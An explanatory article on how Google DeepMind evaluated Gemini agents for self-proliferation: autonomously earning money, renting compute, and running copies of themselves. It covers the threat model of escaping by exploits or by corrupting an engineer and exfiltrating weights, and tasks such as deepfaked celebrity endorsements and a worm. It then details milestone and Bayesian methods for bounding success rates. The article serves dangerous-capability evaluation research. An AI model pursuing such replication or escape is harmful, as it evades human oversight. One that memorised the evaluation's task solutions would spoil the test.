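# Google DeepMind's milestone and expert-help evaluations of Gemini self-proliferation

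## What was tested, and why ten failed runs say little

In early 2024 Google DeepMind tested whether AI agents running on its Gemini language models, first Gemini 1.0 and then Gemini 1.5 Pro, could acquire money and computers and use them to run more AI systems without human help. *Gemma 2* (2024), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, compares Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with a smaller open model and reports that neither Gemini model completed any of the ten tasks from start to finish. Ten failures do not show how close an agent came to succeeding, so the evaluators also divided the tasks into intermediate steps and measured how much help an agent needed from a human expert to get through. They used this to estimate how likely the agent was to succeed alone. Mary Phuong and colleagues described the procedure in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (March 2024).

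### Where the idea came from

Self-proliferation is an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, set up infrastructure and run copies of itself or of other agents without human help. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper led by Google DeepMind researchers, listed it among nine dangerous capabilities and described it more broadly. That description included breaking out of the local environment, for instance by exploiting a software vulnerability or corrupting an engineer, and finding ways to smuggle out the model's code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). It also included earning money through crowdwork or ransomware, spending it on cloud computing and operating a large number of other AI systems.

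That sequence of earning, renting and copying is the threat model behind the tests, or the account of how harm could occur. In her talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong credited work on it to METR, which evaluates what AI models can do autonomously. She also called it "perhaps one of the less likely threat models" that Google DeepMind tests for.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR gave a reason to test for self-proliferation in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They argued that once a system can multiply outside human control, anyone judging its risk has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do with years of running time. Even crude crimes such as blackmail do serious harm at that scale. They called the ability autonomous replication and adaptation and divided it into four parts: making money, turning money into computing power,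 installing and improving itself on new systems, and noticing when a strategy has failed and trying another. They deliberately left out escape, because if someone leaked or stole the weights, the AI would not need to break out.

### Agents, scaffolds and runs

A language model alone only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, a program that turns its text into actions and shows it the results. The model and the scaffold together make an agent. In the METR agents, the scaffold first gave the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a description of the available actions. The model wrote some reasoning and then its next action. The scaffold carried out the action by running a command or Python code, operating a text-based browser, or delegating a subtask to a new agent. It then added the outcome to the text the model read at the next step. This repeated until the agent returned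 an answer or got stuck.

An end-to-end run is one attempt at a whole task, from the start and without help. The success rate is the probability that such a run completes the task. It depends on the whole agent, not only the model, which is why Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results put no upper limit on the risk from a given model. Other people could fine-tune the model (train it further), write a better scaffold or build tools that make the work easier.

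Kinniment and colleagues at METR made four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks. They expected any system capable of real replication to solve most or all of them. The agents completed only the easiest tasks but made fair progress on some of the harder ones. One GPT-4 agent, told to obtain a consenting student's university login with a phishing email, took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks, but it had researched a different person with the same name. A pass-or-fail mark would give that run the same score as one that failed at the first command. The team's grading was only slightly finer, with an added grade of "partially complete".

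Google DeepMind ran its first tests in January 2024, with agents on Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the middle and largest of the family's three sizes. The tasks had a good deal in common with METR's, and in both sets the agent has to set up a Bitcoin wallet and an open-source language model on a cloud server. The Gemini Team reported the result in one sentence of *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the models, which was later revised. It wrote that it "did not find that the agents were close to succeeding on most such tasks". The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and the team gave no number for "close". It promised more detail in a later paper.

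### What ten failures leave open

The simplest way to measure a success rate is to run the task many times and count the successes. This gives an unbiased estimate but is impractical when successes are rare. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that an agent with success rate p needs on average 1/p runs to succeed once. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means 10,000 runs, and there is still a 37% chance that none of them succeeds. If each run took an hour, one task would take more than a year of running time. People would also have to watch much of it if the evaluators worked as METR did, with a human overseer reviewing many of the actions that had side effects. Evaluators still can't ignore rates this low because, as Højmark and colleagues note, even a small chance of success may be unacceptable if the task is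 dangerous enough.

Suppose the evaluators can do only ten runs and all ten fail. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand runs would nearly always produce the same result, so the observed success rate of zero is not a useful estimate. A Bayesian calculation instead gives a range of plausible values for the success rate p. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluators believe about p before any run. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

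Next come the data. Each run fails with probability 1 − p, so ten independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^10. Multiplying the prior by this, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution of belief after the runs. Here its density is 11(1 − p)^10. Low success rates have gained weight and high ones have lost it. The posterior probability that p lies below some value b is

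1 − (1 − b)^11.

A credible bound is the b at which this probability reaches a chosen level. At 97.5% it is

b = 1 − 0.025^(1/11) ≈ 0.285.

So after ten failures out of ten, someone who began with a uniform prior can put 97.5% probability on a success rate below 28.5%, and no lower bound than that is available at this level. An agent that completes the task one time in four is still inside the range. More runs help, but slowly:

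| Runs, all failed | 97.5% credible bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2% |
| 10 | 28.5% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% (about 1 in 2,700) |
| 36,900 | 0.010% (about 1 in 10,000) |

Kinniment and colleagues reported 48 runs for their four agents and 12 tasks, which is one run for each pairing of agent and task (first row of the table).

Before any run, a uniform prior puts a 50% probability on the agent's success rate being above one half, though few people would have expected Gemini 1.0 to do that well on a hard task. A more pessimistic prior would lower the bound, but the added assurance would come from the prior rather than the runs, and anyone who doubted the prior would have no reason to accept that assurance. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), the Google DeepMind evaluators used uniform priors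 and the 97.5% level when they combined milestones, with ten runs at each.

The same authors distinguish a credible bound from a confidence bound. A 97.5% confidence bound comes from a procedure that errs at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the true success rate is. A 97.5% credible bound doesn't guarantee this for every true rate. For example, an agent that succeeds 29% of the time fails ten times in a row in 3.3% of cases, and the evaluators would then report a bound of 28.5%, which is too low. The confidence bound for ten failures is 30.8%, so the difference hardly matters with ten runs. Statisticians have long studied tests that record no events, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace the standard limits back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

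It is also hard to tell agents apart from ten runs. Højmark and colleagues observe that a single mistake in a long task can make the whole attempt fail, so a small drop in the error rate can raise the success rate enormously. If a task has 50 steps that must all go right, and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 83% of the time completes the task about once in 11,000 runs. At 95% per step, it completes the task about once in 13. The second agent is about 850 times as likely to succeed, but it still has a 45% chance of failing all ten runs. An evaluator who looked only at the final results could easily record 0 out of 10 for both.

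### A measure of partial progress

This was a practical problem for Google DeepMind because the laboratory wanted early warning. The Gemini Team described its dangerous-capability tests as an early warning system. Phuong said in the talk that the laboratory intends its evaluations to trigger some time before a capability becomes dangerous in practice, and has committed to putting safety measures in place when they do. When a model fails an evaluation, the evaluators therefore want to know how long it will be before a later model passes. A yes-or-no result doesn't help them predict this because it doesn't show partial progress. Phuong hoped to replace it with a fairly continuous measure that evaluators could plot over time to predict when the evaluation would trigger. She said that very little such work was being done, and described her laboratory's own as initial.

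Such a measure can still be used to compare successive models if its estimates are wrong by about the same factor each time, although a date forecast from them may be too late. But when the measure is used to set an upper bound on a dangerous ability, underestimating is the worst kind of error.

Phuong and colleagues devised a procedure with four methods, which evaluators try in order until one gives an estimate. They begin with end-to-end runs, where the share of successes is the estimate. If no run succeeds, they use milestones, intermediate results that they assume the agent must reach in a fixed order to complete the task. For each milestone, they start the agent with all the earlier ones already complete and measure how often it reaches that milestone. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate for the whole task.

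When the agent never gets past a milestone, the evaluators use expert best-of-N. At each step the model proposes N possible next actions, ranked by how probable the model makes them, and a human expert picks the first that makes progress. The evaluators measure the expert's help in bits. An action further down the list counts as more bits, and each bit halves the implied probability that the agent would succeed without help. As a last resort, the evaluators use a golden solution, a sequence of correct actions for the task written by a human, and calculate the probability that the model would have produced exactly those actions. This probability can be many orders of magnitude below the agent's real success rate, because the agent might complete the task in many other ways.

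## The ten tasks and their division into milestones

Google DeepMind's ten tasks range from opening an email account to implementing a research paper. They fall roughly into three groups: acquiring resources, setting up infrastructure and improving AI models. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* lists the tasks by name and documents a public version that others can run.

### The tasks

| Group | Task | What the agent has to do | Milestones that need no browser |
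|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Bitcoin wallet | Set up a wallet and generate an address | 2, 3 |
| Resources | Build product | Build something people would pay for | 1, 3–6 |
| Resources | Celebrity endorsement | Edit a podcast so that a celebrity seems to ask for donations | 3, 5–7 |
| Resources | Track employee | Keep track of a particular employee | 3 |
| Infrastructure | Email setup | Set up an email account | none |
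| Infrastructure | Install model | Set up an open-source language model on a cloud server | 1–5 |
| Infrastructure | Install web agent | Set up an agent that works through a web browser | 2, 3 |
| Improving models | Inference efficiency | Make a trained model run faster or more cheaply | 2–5 |
| Improving models | Distillation | Train a small model to imitate a larger one | 1–5 |
| Improving models | Implement paper | Turn a research paper into working code, from scratch | 1–4 |

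*Dangerous Capability Evals* describes the product, podcast and paper tasks, and *Gemma 2* gives the task involving a language model on a cloud server as an example. The public documentation names Install web agent, Track employee, Inference efficiency and Distillation but doesn't describe them, so any account of what they require is partly a guess based on their names.

Track employee is the hardest task to place. Watching a person earns no money by itself, but it could help prepare a profitable deception. METR's phishing task required the agent to research a real student before writing to them. All but one of the listed milestones in Track employee require a browser, which suggests that the task is mostly online research.

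The first two groups match the definition of self-proliferation. Improving models goes beyond it, and Phuong's talk presented this as a separate ability, "self-improvement or ML ability". One reason to include it is that an AI that pays for its own computers can run more copies for the same money if each copy needs less computing. But the total score then mixes two abilities, so a model that had improved only at machine-learning code would seem closer to self-proliferation.

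None of the tasks covers the whole sequence of earning money, renting computers and running copies on them. An agent that completed all ten would have shown that it can do many of the steps separately, when told to do each one. Phuong called the link between the laboratory's evaluations and its threat models "very rough".

### How a run works

The agent has a command line, where it types commands and reads the output, and a text-based browser. The browser shows a web page as a text list of its elements, and the agent writes text to search the web and operate the page. In the public version, an agent can pass 32 milestones with the command line alone. Email setup always needs the browser.

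According to *Gemma 2*, the ten tasks have 45 milestones. Bitcoin wallet has three, Implement paper has four, and Celebrity endorsement has at least seven. The evaluators ran the agent ten times at each milestone without guidance, meaning no expert chose among its proposed actions. That makes 40 runs per model for Implement paper and 450 for all ten tasks.

Ten runs at every milestone take roughly as much computing as ten attempts that reach the end of the task, because each run covers only part of it. The runs are also spread more usefully across the task. If an agent nearly always fails at the first obstacle, ten attempts from the start provide almost no information about the later ones.

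For each later milestone, the evaluators used the human-written golden solution to complete the earlier milestones before the agent started. If the milestone is to create a wallet, for example, the wallet software is already on the machine. The evaluators need to restore this state before each new run, or the agent will find what its previous attempt left behind.

Kinniment and colleagues had used a simpler form of this idea. Their agents often failed to create accounts with email providers and other web services, so for most tasks the team supplied login details and tested what the agents could do after that. Google DeepMind made opening an email account a separate task and gave agents a similar head start on every later milestone.

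However, the golden solution is only one way to reach a milestone, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that runs from prepared states may not represent runs from the states an agent reaches by itself. A person may leave a clean folder with sensible file names where the agent would have left half-installed packages and a wrong setting, which makes the next milestone easier than it would be in a real attempt. The next milestone can also be harder if the person chose tools that the agent uses badly and would not have chosen.

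Højmark and colleagues used a different method in their own experiments. They started each later milestone from a state the agent had reached in a successful run, chosen at random from those runs. This keeps the starting point closer to what the agent would really face, but when an agent had never passed a milestone, they had to use a human solution instead. They found that such solutions could raise or lower the estimates. The Gemini agents failed many milestones in all ten runs, so a human solution was often the only way to test the next milestone.

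A person supervised the runs, partly for safety, since an agent with a command line and a live internet connection can do real damage. Someone also has to stop the agent when it reaches the milestone, before it continues with the rest of the task, or decide that it is stuck. The alternative is a limit on the number of actions, which is easier to apply consistently but cuts off a slow agent that would have reached the milestone.

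### What makes a division valid

Multiplying the success rates at the milestones gives the chance that the agent completes the task by one particular route. This equals its overall chance of completing the task only if every milestone is necessary and the order is fixed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues include both requirements in the formal conditions of their own model, which state that the agent can't skip a milestone and that no other route leads to the goal. In practice, a grader must also be able to tell when the agent has passed a milestone.

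An agent that can get around a milestone may fail it every time and still complete the task. Højmark and colleagues saw this in their own test tasks. One had a step with 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed all the preceding work could still guess correctly one time in 12. In another, they expected the model to solve a problem in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour, an unusual but valid method that nobody would have thought to list as a milestone.

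Putting milestones in the wrong order can make the estimated success rate too low because of how runs are graded. Suppose a task needs both A and B, and the agent manages A in 10% of attempts and B in 90%, whichever it does first. The task succeeds in 9% of attempts, which is also the product of the two rates. Now suppose the evaluators put A first, but half the runs begin with B, and the grader records those runs as failures because they aren't making progress on A. The measured rate for A drops to 5% and the estimate for the task to 4.5%, even though the agent is as capable as before.

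Recognising a pass, one of the three requirements, can be difficult because an agent may solve a step without showing it, show it in the wrong format, or fail to report it. Højmark and colleagues saw models guess the output of a long program without running it. If the milestone was to execute the program, a strict grader would fail such a run, although the agent had everything it needed to continue.

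Automatic grading makes this more restrictive, because the instructions have to specify what the agent should submit and in what form so that a program can check it. Those instructions also reveal the steps, and for some tasks, working out the steps is most of the difficulty. Højmark and colleagues give the example of building a biological weapon, where choosing an experiment might be much harder than carrying it out. They also advise against using a language model as the grader when success is rare, because it would be judging solutions to problems it can't reliably solve. Google DeepMind avoided both problems by using human supervisors, but this took a lot of their time.

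Most of these faults make the estimate too low, since they leave out ways of succeeding.

### A good division, a doubtful one and a task without any

Bitcoin wallet is the example that Højmark and colleagues single out as well suited to the method, and *Gemma 2* calls it the easiest of the tasks. Its milestones are:

1. Download the wallet software.
2. Create a wallet.
3. Generate an address.

For the first milestone, the agent starts with an empty machine and has to find the wallet software online and download it. For the second, the software is already on the machine and the agent has to use it to create a wallet. For the third, the wallet also exists, and the agent only has to produce an address that can receive bitcoin. The agent attempts each milestone ten times, for a total of 30 runs.

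The order is nearly fixed, because the software creates the wallet and the wallet provides the address. The grader can check each step by looking for a specific item: a program on the machine, a wallet file, or an address. The address contains a built-in checksum that exposes typing errors and most invented strings. Højmark and colleagues found it difficult to imagine another way of doing the task, and expected milestones to give a more precise estimate here than complete runs would.

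However, a competent programmer can also write a short script that calculates a Bitcoin address from a secret random number, without downloading any wallet software. Whether this would count depends on the wording of the task. Kinniment and colleagues asked for a wallet that was ready to send and receive payments, and an address alone is only enough to receive them. I don't expect a shortcut like this to have mattered for Gemini 1.0, but the better a model is at programming, the less safe it is to assume that it will download the software first.

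Build product divides less cleanly into milestones. Its second milestone is signing up for Spoonacular, a service that supplies programs with data about food and recipes, and its third is installing Flask, a Python toolkit for building web applications. Højmark and colleagues note that the agent should be able to install Flask first without trouble. The public version supports this, since signing up requires the browser, while the agent can install Flask from the command line. Many programmers would install their tools before looking for data, and an agent that sensibly did the same could lose credit at the second milestone.

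These milestones may not be necessary for success either. Unless the instructions require both Spoonacular and Flask, an agent could build a saleable product that has nothing to do with recipes, use another framework, and pass neither milestone. The prepared states make this hard to see, because an agent that starts with a Spoonacular account and a half-built Flask application will probably continue with them. In that case, the later runs measure how well the agent finishes a product that someone else started.

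The evaluators also found it hard to define milestones for another task, Worm. A worm is a program that spreads copies of itself from computer to computer, and this one was to send queries to a language model. The next steps depended heavily on that model's capability and behavior, so the evaluators could not specify them in advance. Worm is not among the ten tasks in the public version, which are numbered up to 12 but skip 6 and 11.

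A self-copying program is a very literal case of self-proliferation, yet it fits the method badly. Other realistic tasks do too. Højmark and colleagues looked at METR's public tasks and judged that most don't divide easily into milestones. In one, the agent has to fix several bugs in no clear order. In another, it has to build a website for playing hexagonal chess, which it could do with any of many web frameworks. If evaluators keep only the tasks that divide neatly, their set will favour fixed procedures over open-ended work. Højmark and colleagues expect milestones to become less useful as evaluations grow more complex.

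### Running the public version

Inspect Evals is a collection of tests that run on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. According to Jay, who heads technology and standards for the collection, Arcadia Impact maintains it under contract to the institute. Users can run each of the ten tasks from start to finish or test a single milestone.

By default, a person has to approve every step the agent takes because, according to the documentation, the agent has unlimited access to the web and the local file system, and could send spam, download malicious content or delete files. Users who trust a model can switch to automatic approval for some tools, such as the command line. Without automatic approval, if a run takes 20 actions, ten runs at each of 45 milestones would require 9,000 approvals for one model.

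The solutions and hints are in an encrypted archive to keep them out of future models' training data when somebody collects text from GitHub, where the code is hosted. A model that had memorized the solutions would pass milestones without having the ability they are meant to measure. The encryption does little more than block automatic collection, because the setup instructions include the password. Jay suggests a more general test for anyone about to publish an evaluation: whether it would be all right for AI companies to train on it, which for self-proliferation it presumably would not be.

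The current version of Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* no longer includes the third mode, expert best-of-N. The maintainers removed it because it was broken, and they invite others to recover the code from the project's history and repair it. An earlier version describes the mode with 16 proposed actions at each step, as in the original paper. The summary at the top of the current documentation still lists the mode as available, which may mislead people planning a replication.

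Without that mode, users can repeat the complete runs and the milestone runs, but they cannot measure expert help. This matters most for weak agents, because if an agent fails a milestone in all ten attempts, the public version does not show whether it needed one hint or fifty. To compare a new model with Google DeepMind's figures for expert help, a team would have to repair the code and then find experts whose choices would be similar to those of the original experts.

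Even the milestone results are not directly comparable. Users have to set the number of repetitions, and the example commands run each test only once. The Install model task requires cloud servers and a login token for Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, and the Distillation task requires a token and a key for Google's programming interface. The agent uses Inspect's tools instead of Google DeepMind's 2024 scaffold, and the websites it visits may have changed their sign-up forms in the years since. A team that finds a higher success rate for a newer model should therefore also run an older one on the same setup, to see how much of the difference comes from the model.

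## Turning milestone results into an upper bound on success

Suppose a task has k milestones, all necessary and in a fixed order. Let p1 be the chance that the agent reaches the first, p2 the chance that it reaches the second once it has reached the first, and so on. The success rate for the whole task is the product

p = p1 × p2 × … × pk.

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) illustrates the formula with coin flips. A fair coin lands heads m times in a row with probability 1/2^m, which for ten flips is 1 in 1,024. Measuring that chance well by counting only complete runs of ten heads would take many thousands of attempts. A few hundred single flips are enough to show that each lands heads about half the time, and multiplying the ten individual probabilities gives the chance of ten heads in a row.

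The formula is exact as a rule of probability, but Google DeepMind's evaluators measured the later rates from prepared states, and these rates can differ from an agent's chances when it reaches those stages on its own. *FORTIS* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their permissions, has the same problem. A model first chooses a skill (a packaged procedure) and then uses one, but the second stage always starts with the correct skill. Multiplying the two scores puts every model below 15%. *FORTIS* calls this product an optimistic upper bound because it ignores how a wrong choice affects what follows. Overestimating success does little harm when the aim is to put a ceiling on a dangerous ability, but routes that bypass a milestone make the estimate too low.

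The simplest way to use the formula is to replace each chance with the share of runs that succeeded, which is how Højmark and colleagues describe the method. This breaks down if the agent fails every run at any one milestone, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

### The Bayesian version

The evaluators therefore used a probability distribution for each milestone instead of a single rate. They gave each milestone its own uniform prior. If the agent passes n of N runs, the posterior is the beta distribution Beta(n + 1, N − n + 1), with mean (n + 1)/(N + 2). Three passes in ten runs give Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 1/3. Zero passes in ten give Beta(1, 11), the distribution described earlier, with a mean of 1/12.

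They also assumed that the priors were independent, so learning about one milestone would not change their beliefs about another. The posteriors are then independent too, and together they determine the distribution of the product. One way to estimate it is to draw a random value from each posterior, multiply the values and repeat many times. The reported bound is the number that 97.5% of the products fall below.

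In *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011), Zuev, Beck and colleagues had used the same combination of uniform priors, beta posteriors and a product to estimate how likely a structure is to fail in an earthquake. They chose uniform priors because these express the greatest uncertainty about a rate known only to lie between 0 and 1. They added that the choice hardly matters when the number of samples is large, and their examples used 300 or 1,000 at each stage, compared with Google DeepMind's ten.

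### Forty failures on "Implement paper"

The "Implement paper" task, which has four milestones, is the simplest example of the calculation. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. The published upper bound on the success rate was below 1 in 2,700 for both models.

Each milestone has the posterior Beta(1, 11). Since the four are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

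(1/12)^4 = 1/20,736.

The distribution's median is about 1 in 140,000, but a long tail of larger values pulls the mean up to 1 in 20,736. The 97.5th percentile is just under 1 in 2,700, which matches the published figure.

With complete runs and a uniform prior, the evaluators would have needed about 10,000 failures to reach the same bound, instead of the forty short runs per model they used. The bound is the same for both models, although Ultra is larger, because the models cannot be ranked from failures alone.

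If the agent had failed all ten runs at only one milestone and passed all ten at each of the other three, the mean would be (11/12)^3 × 1/12, or about 1 in 16. The figure for Implement paper is much lower because it combines four separate sets of failures.

### Other readings of the same record

The table below shows how much of the bound comes from the failures and how much from the assumptions used to combine them. Only the first row is a published bound. The other rows are new calculations for forty failures, all at the 97.5% level.

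| How to read forty failures | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Ten at each of four milestones, independent uniform priors | just under 1 in 2,700 |
| The same, without any prior (confidence limit) | 1 in 16,600 |
| The same, with a uniform prior on the whole task, divided evenly among the milestones | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Four separate bounds of 28.5%, multiplied | 1 in 152 |
| Forty complete runs, with the prior that four uniform priors imply | 1 in 21 |
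| Forty complete runs, uniform prior | 1 in 12 |
| Ten at each of four milestones, with any link between successes allowed | 1 in 11 |

Multiplying the four separate upper bounds gives a looser bound on the product of the rates than 97.5% confidence requires. It assumes that all four rates are at the top of their ranges at once, which is very unlikely if the rates are independent.

Forty failed complete runs with a uniform prior would give an upper bound of 8.6%, or about 1 in 12. That is more than 200 times the published bound for the same number of failures. Comparing equal numbers of failures favours complete runs, if anything, because an attempt at the whole task can take much longer than an attempt at a single milestone.

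Part of this gap could come from the priors, because four uniform priors together already make success on the whole task unlikely. If we isolate their effect by giving the forty complete runs the same pessimistic prior, the bound falls from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 21, less than a factor of two. The remaining factor of about 130 comes from treating the milestones as four separate steps, all of which the agent has to complete.

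The confidence limit leads to the same conclusion without a prior. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues keep the combinations of milestone success rates that would give forty failures in a row at least a 2.5% chance. The product of the four rates is largest when they are equal, at about 8.8% each, which gives an upper bound of 0.0881⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

The uniform priors made the published bound looser than it would have been without them. Each uniform prior gives high success rates a lot of weight, and ten failures don't entirely remove that weight. The bound is cautious in this respect. If the four milestones are necessary and the runs are independent, an agent with a success rate of 1 in 2,700 would produce forty failures at most 0.25% of the time.

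These precautions don't help if the chances of passing the milestones can't be multiplied together. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, studied a related problem in software, where engineers may be able to test the components but not the whole system. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues explain how their result carries over. If a system fails only when every component fails, and nothing is assumed about how those failures are linked, separate tests of the components give no better bound than the same number of tests of the whole system. Completing a task has the same structure, since a task is completed only when every milestone is passed. For the forty runs, the formula gives ln(40)/40, or 9.2%.

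The published figure therefore depends mainly on the assumptions that all four milestones are necessary and that the chances of passing them can be multiplied as if they were independent. More runs at each milestone would not test either assumption.

### What the priors imply before any run

A uniform prior on each milestone looks neutral, but it doesn't amount to a neutral view of the whole task. The product of several numbers between 0 and 1 is usually small, so the expected success rate falls with every milestone that the evaluators add. The table shows what they would believe before running the agent at all:

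| Milestones | Median success rate | Mean success rate | 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 18.7% | 25% | 78.5% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 6.25% | 33.6% |
| 8 | 0.047% (about 1 in 2,100) | 0.39% | 3.2% |

With a uniform prior on each of eight milestones, evaluators could report an upper bound of 3.2% on the chance of success without doing a single run. That is slightly tighter than the 3.6% they would get from 100 failed runs of the complete task with one uniform prior on overall success.

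Dividing a task into more milestones also makes the same number of failures seem like stronger evidence against success. Forty failed runs spread over eight milestones, five at each, give a bound of about 1 in 800,000. Spread over four milestones, they give 1 in 2,700. The bound is lower with eight milestones because the evaluators have assumed twice as many necessary steps.

In practice, dividing a milestone in two often has a milder effect, because the agent can do one of the halves. If it passes all ten runs at an added step, the mean estimate falls only by a factor of 11/12. But these reductions multiply, so an agent that passes all ten runs at each of eight milestones has a mean estimate of (11/12)^8, or about 50%.

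Reliability engineers call this problem the Bayesian aggregation anomaly. Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, gives the example of a system that works only if both of its components work. In ten tests, the system fails once, because of the first component. An analyst can put a uniform prior on each component or a single uniform prior on the system. The first choice works out to a mean system failure probability of 23.6%, and the second to 16.7%. When Guarro instead derived the system prior from the component priors, the two results nearly matched.

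Guarro concludes that an analyst cannot claim complete ignorance about both the components and the system. Evaluators who use milestones therefore have to decide whether to assume ignorance about each milestone or about the whole task. If they know nothing about how likely an agent is to complete the task, four independent uniform priors on the milestones misstate their view.

They could instead start from a prior on the whole task and divide it among the milestones. The third row of the earlier table shows the result for Implement paper, using a uniform prior on overall success and four identical, independent milestone priors whose product has that distribution. Splitting the task into more milestones would then leave the prior on overall success unchanged. The bound after forty failures is about 1 in 1,100, roughly two and a half times as high as the published one. That difference is small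 compared with the gap between 1 in 2,700 and 1 in 12.

Spacecraft engineers sometimes have good reason to work from the top down. Guarro notes that launch records support a range of 1% to 10% for the chance that a typical large US government-certified rocket fails, while nobody has comparable data on a single valve under launch conditions. Predictions built up from component data had put the failure rate too low by a factor of ten or more. That error came from poor component data, not uniform priors, but engineers could see it by checking the predictions against the launch record. Evaluators of AI agents have no such record for a task that no agent has completed.

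There is also a case for analyzing the milestones separately. *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* finds that component-level and system-level analyses almost inevitably disagree, and describes the component-level one as more accurate but more expensive. Runs at later milestones also provide information that ten complete runs may not. I would keep the milestone data and change the prior, or at least report the bound under both priors.

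### The real gain: lower variance

The strongest argument for milestones is that they give steadier estimates when the agent sometimes succeeds. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each one once in 20 runs, so its true success rate on the whole task is 1 in 400. The evaluators can make 100 complete runs, or 100 runs at each milestone.

With complete runs, the estimate is the share of successes. Its variance, the average squared distance from the true rate, is p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p² puts it on a scale relative to the true rate:

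(1 − p)/(Np) = 0.9975/0.25 = 3.99.

For one milestone, the same formula gives 0.95/5 = 0.19. The relative variance of the product of two independent estimates is

(1 + 0.19)^2 − 1 = 0.416.

The ratio of 3.99 to 0.416 is about 9.6. A published simulation that repeated both experiments ten million times gave a ratio of 9.5.

The typical error of the complete-run estimate is twice the true rate, compared with about 65% of the true rate for the milestone estimate. The two methods differ even more in how often their estimate is zero. This happens 78% of the time with complete runs, because all 100 fail. It happens only about 1% of the time with milestones, because the agent would have to fail all 100 runs at one of the two milestones.

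Højmark and colleagues prove that, with the same number of runs at each stage, milestones never increase the variance as long as the product formula holds. Their proof adds the milestones' relative variances but leaves out the products of those variances. For this example, that would give a ratio of 10.5 instead of 9.6, but including the products doesn't change their conclusion.

Each additional milestone helps less than the last. If the overall rate stays at 1 in 400 and the milestones are equally hard, four milestones reduce the relative variance to 0.146, eight to 0.093 and sixteen to 0.075. Most of the reduction comes from the first division, so evaluators have little statistical reason to split a task into very small steps. Each new milestone also adds an assumption about how the agent must proceed, which is a good reason to avoid using too many.

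The gain also shrinks when there are few runs. With ten runs at each of the two milestones, the variance is only about 5.4 times lower than with ten complete runs, and the product of the observed rates is zero 84% of the time. Google DeepMind's situation was closer to this, because neither Gemini model passed any milestone on Implement paper, so every observed rate was zero. Low variance also doesn't protect against bias, so evaluators need to calibrate the method by comparing its estimates with known success rates.

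### The comparison with subset simulation

Breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones is an old idea. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace it to Kahn and Harris's 1951 work on how particles pass through a material. The version closest to the milestone method is subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed in 2001 to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in an earthquake.

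Zuev explains why engineers needed it. Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes a million ordinary simulations, and each may require a long calculation of how the structure moves. Subset simulation reaches the rare event in stages:

1. Simulate the building under a modest number of random earthquakes and record how far the roof moves in each.
2. Rank the results and set a threshold that the most extreme 10% exceed.
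3. Starting from those cases, generate new ones that also exceed the threshold, by making small random changes and rejecting any result that falls below it.
4. Rank the new cases, raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches the movement that counts as failure.

If four stages each have a probability of one tenth, the product is 1 in 10,000. If the samples were independent, about 14,400 simulations would achieve the same 10% accuracy, by Zuev and colleagues' error formula. The real number is higher because cases generated from one another are similar, but it can still be far below a million.

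Subset simulation uses the same product formula as the milestone method, but Højmark and colleagues point out that the two methods obtain their starting points differently. Subset simulation generates them from cases that passed the previous threshold, using a procedure designed to reproduce the right distribution. Google DeepMind's prepared states all came from one human-written solution, so they could not represent the variety of states that the agent's own successful runs might have reached.

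The methods also place their intermediate steps differently. Zuev and colleagues calculate that subset simulation is most efficient when about 20% of cases pass each stage, and nearly as efficient anywhere between 10% and 30%. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) still uses this range. If the steps are too hard, each becomes a rare-event problem itself, and if they are too easy, the method needs too many of them. The algorithm avoids both problems by setting each threshold after the results are available.

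Evaluators choose milestones in advance, based on what the task seems to require. An agent with a 20% chance of passing a milestone would fail all ten runs there about 11% of the time. The chance of this happening at four such milestones in a row is about 1 in 7,500. The milestones in the "Implement paper" task were almost certainly much too hard for the Gemini agents to yield a useful estimate by this method. Subset simulation would have set an easier threshold.

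It can do so only because roof movement is a continuous quantity, so we can tell which of two safe buildings came closer to failing. Failed attempts to implement a research paper have no obvious equivalent measure. One possible substitute is a measurement taken inside the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a related method, adaptive multilevel splitting, to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The method produced fewer probability estimates of zero than ordinary sampling did. Google DeepMind had no such measurement in 2024, and judged how close Gemini came to success by how much help an expert had to give.

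## Counting expert help in bits

Google DeepMind designed expert best-of-N for milestones that an agent failed in all ten runs, according to Inspect Evals.

### The procedure

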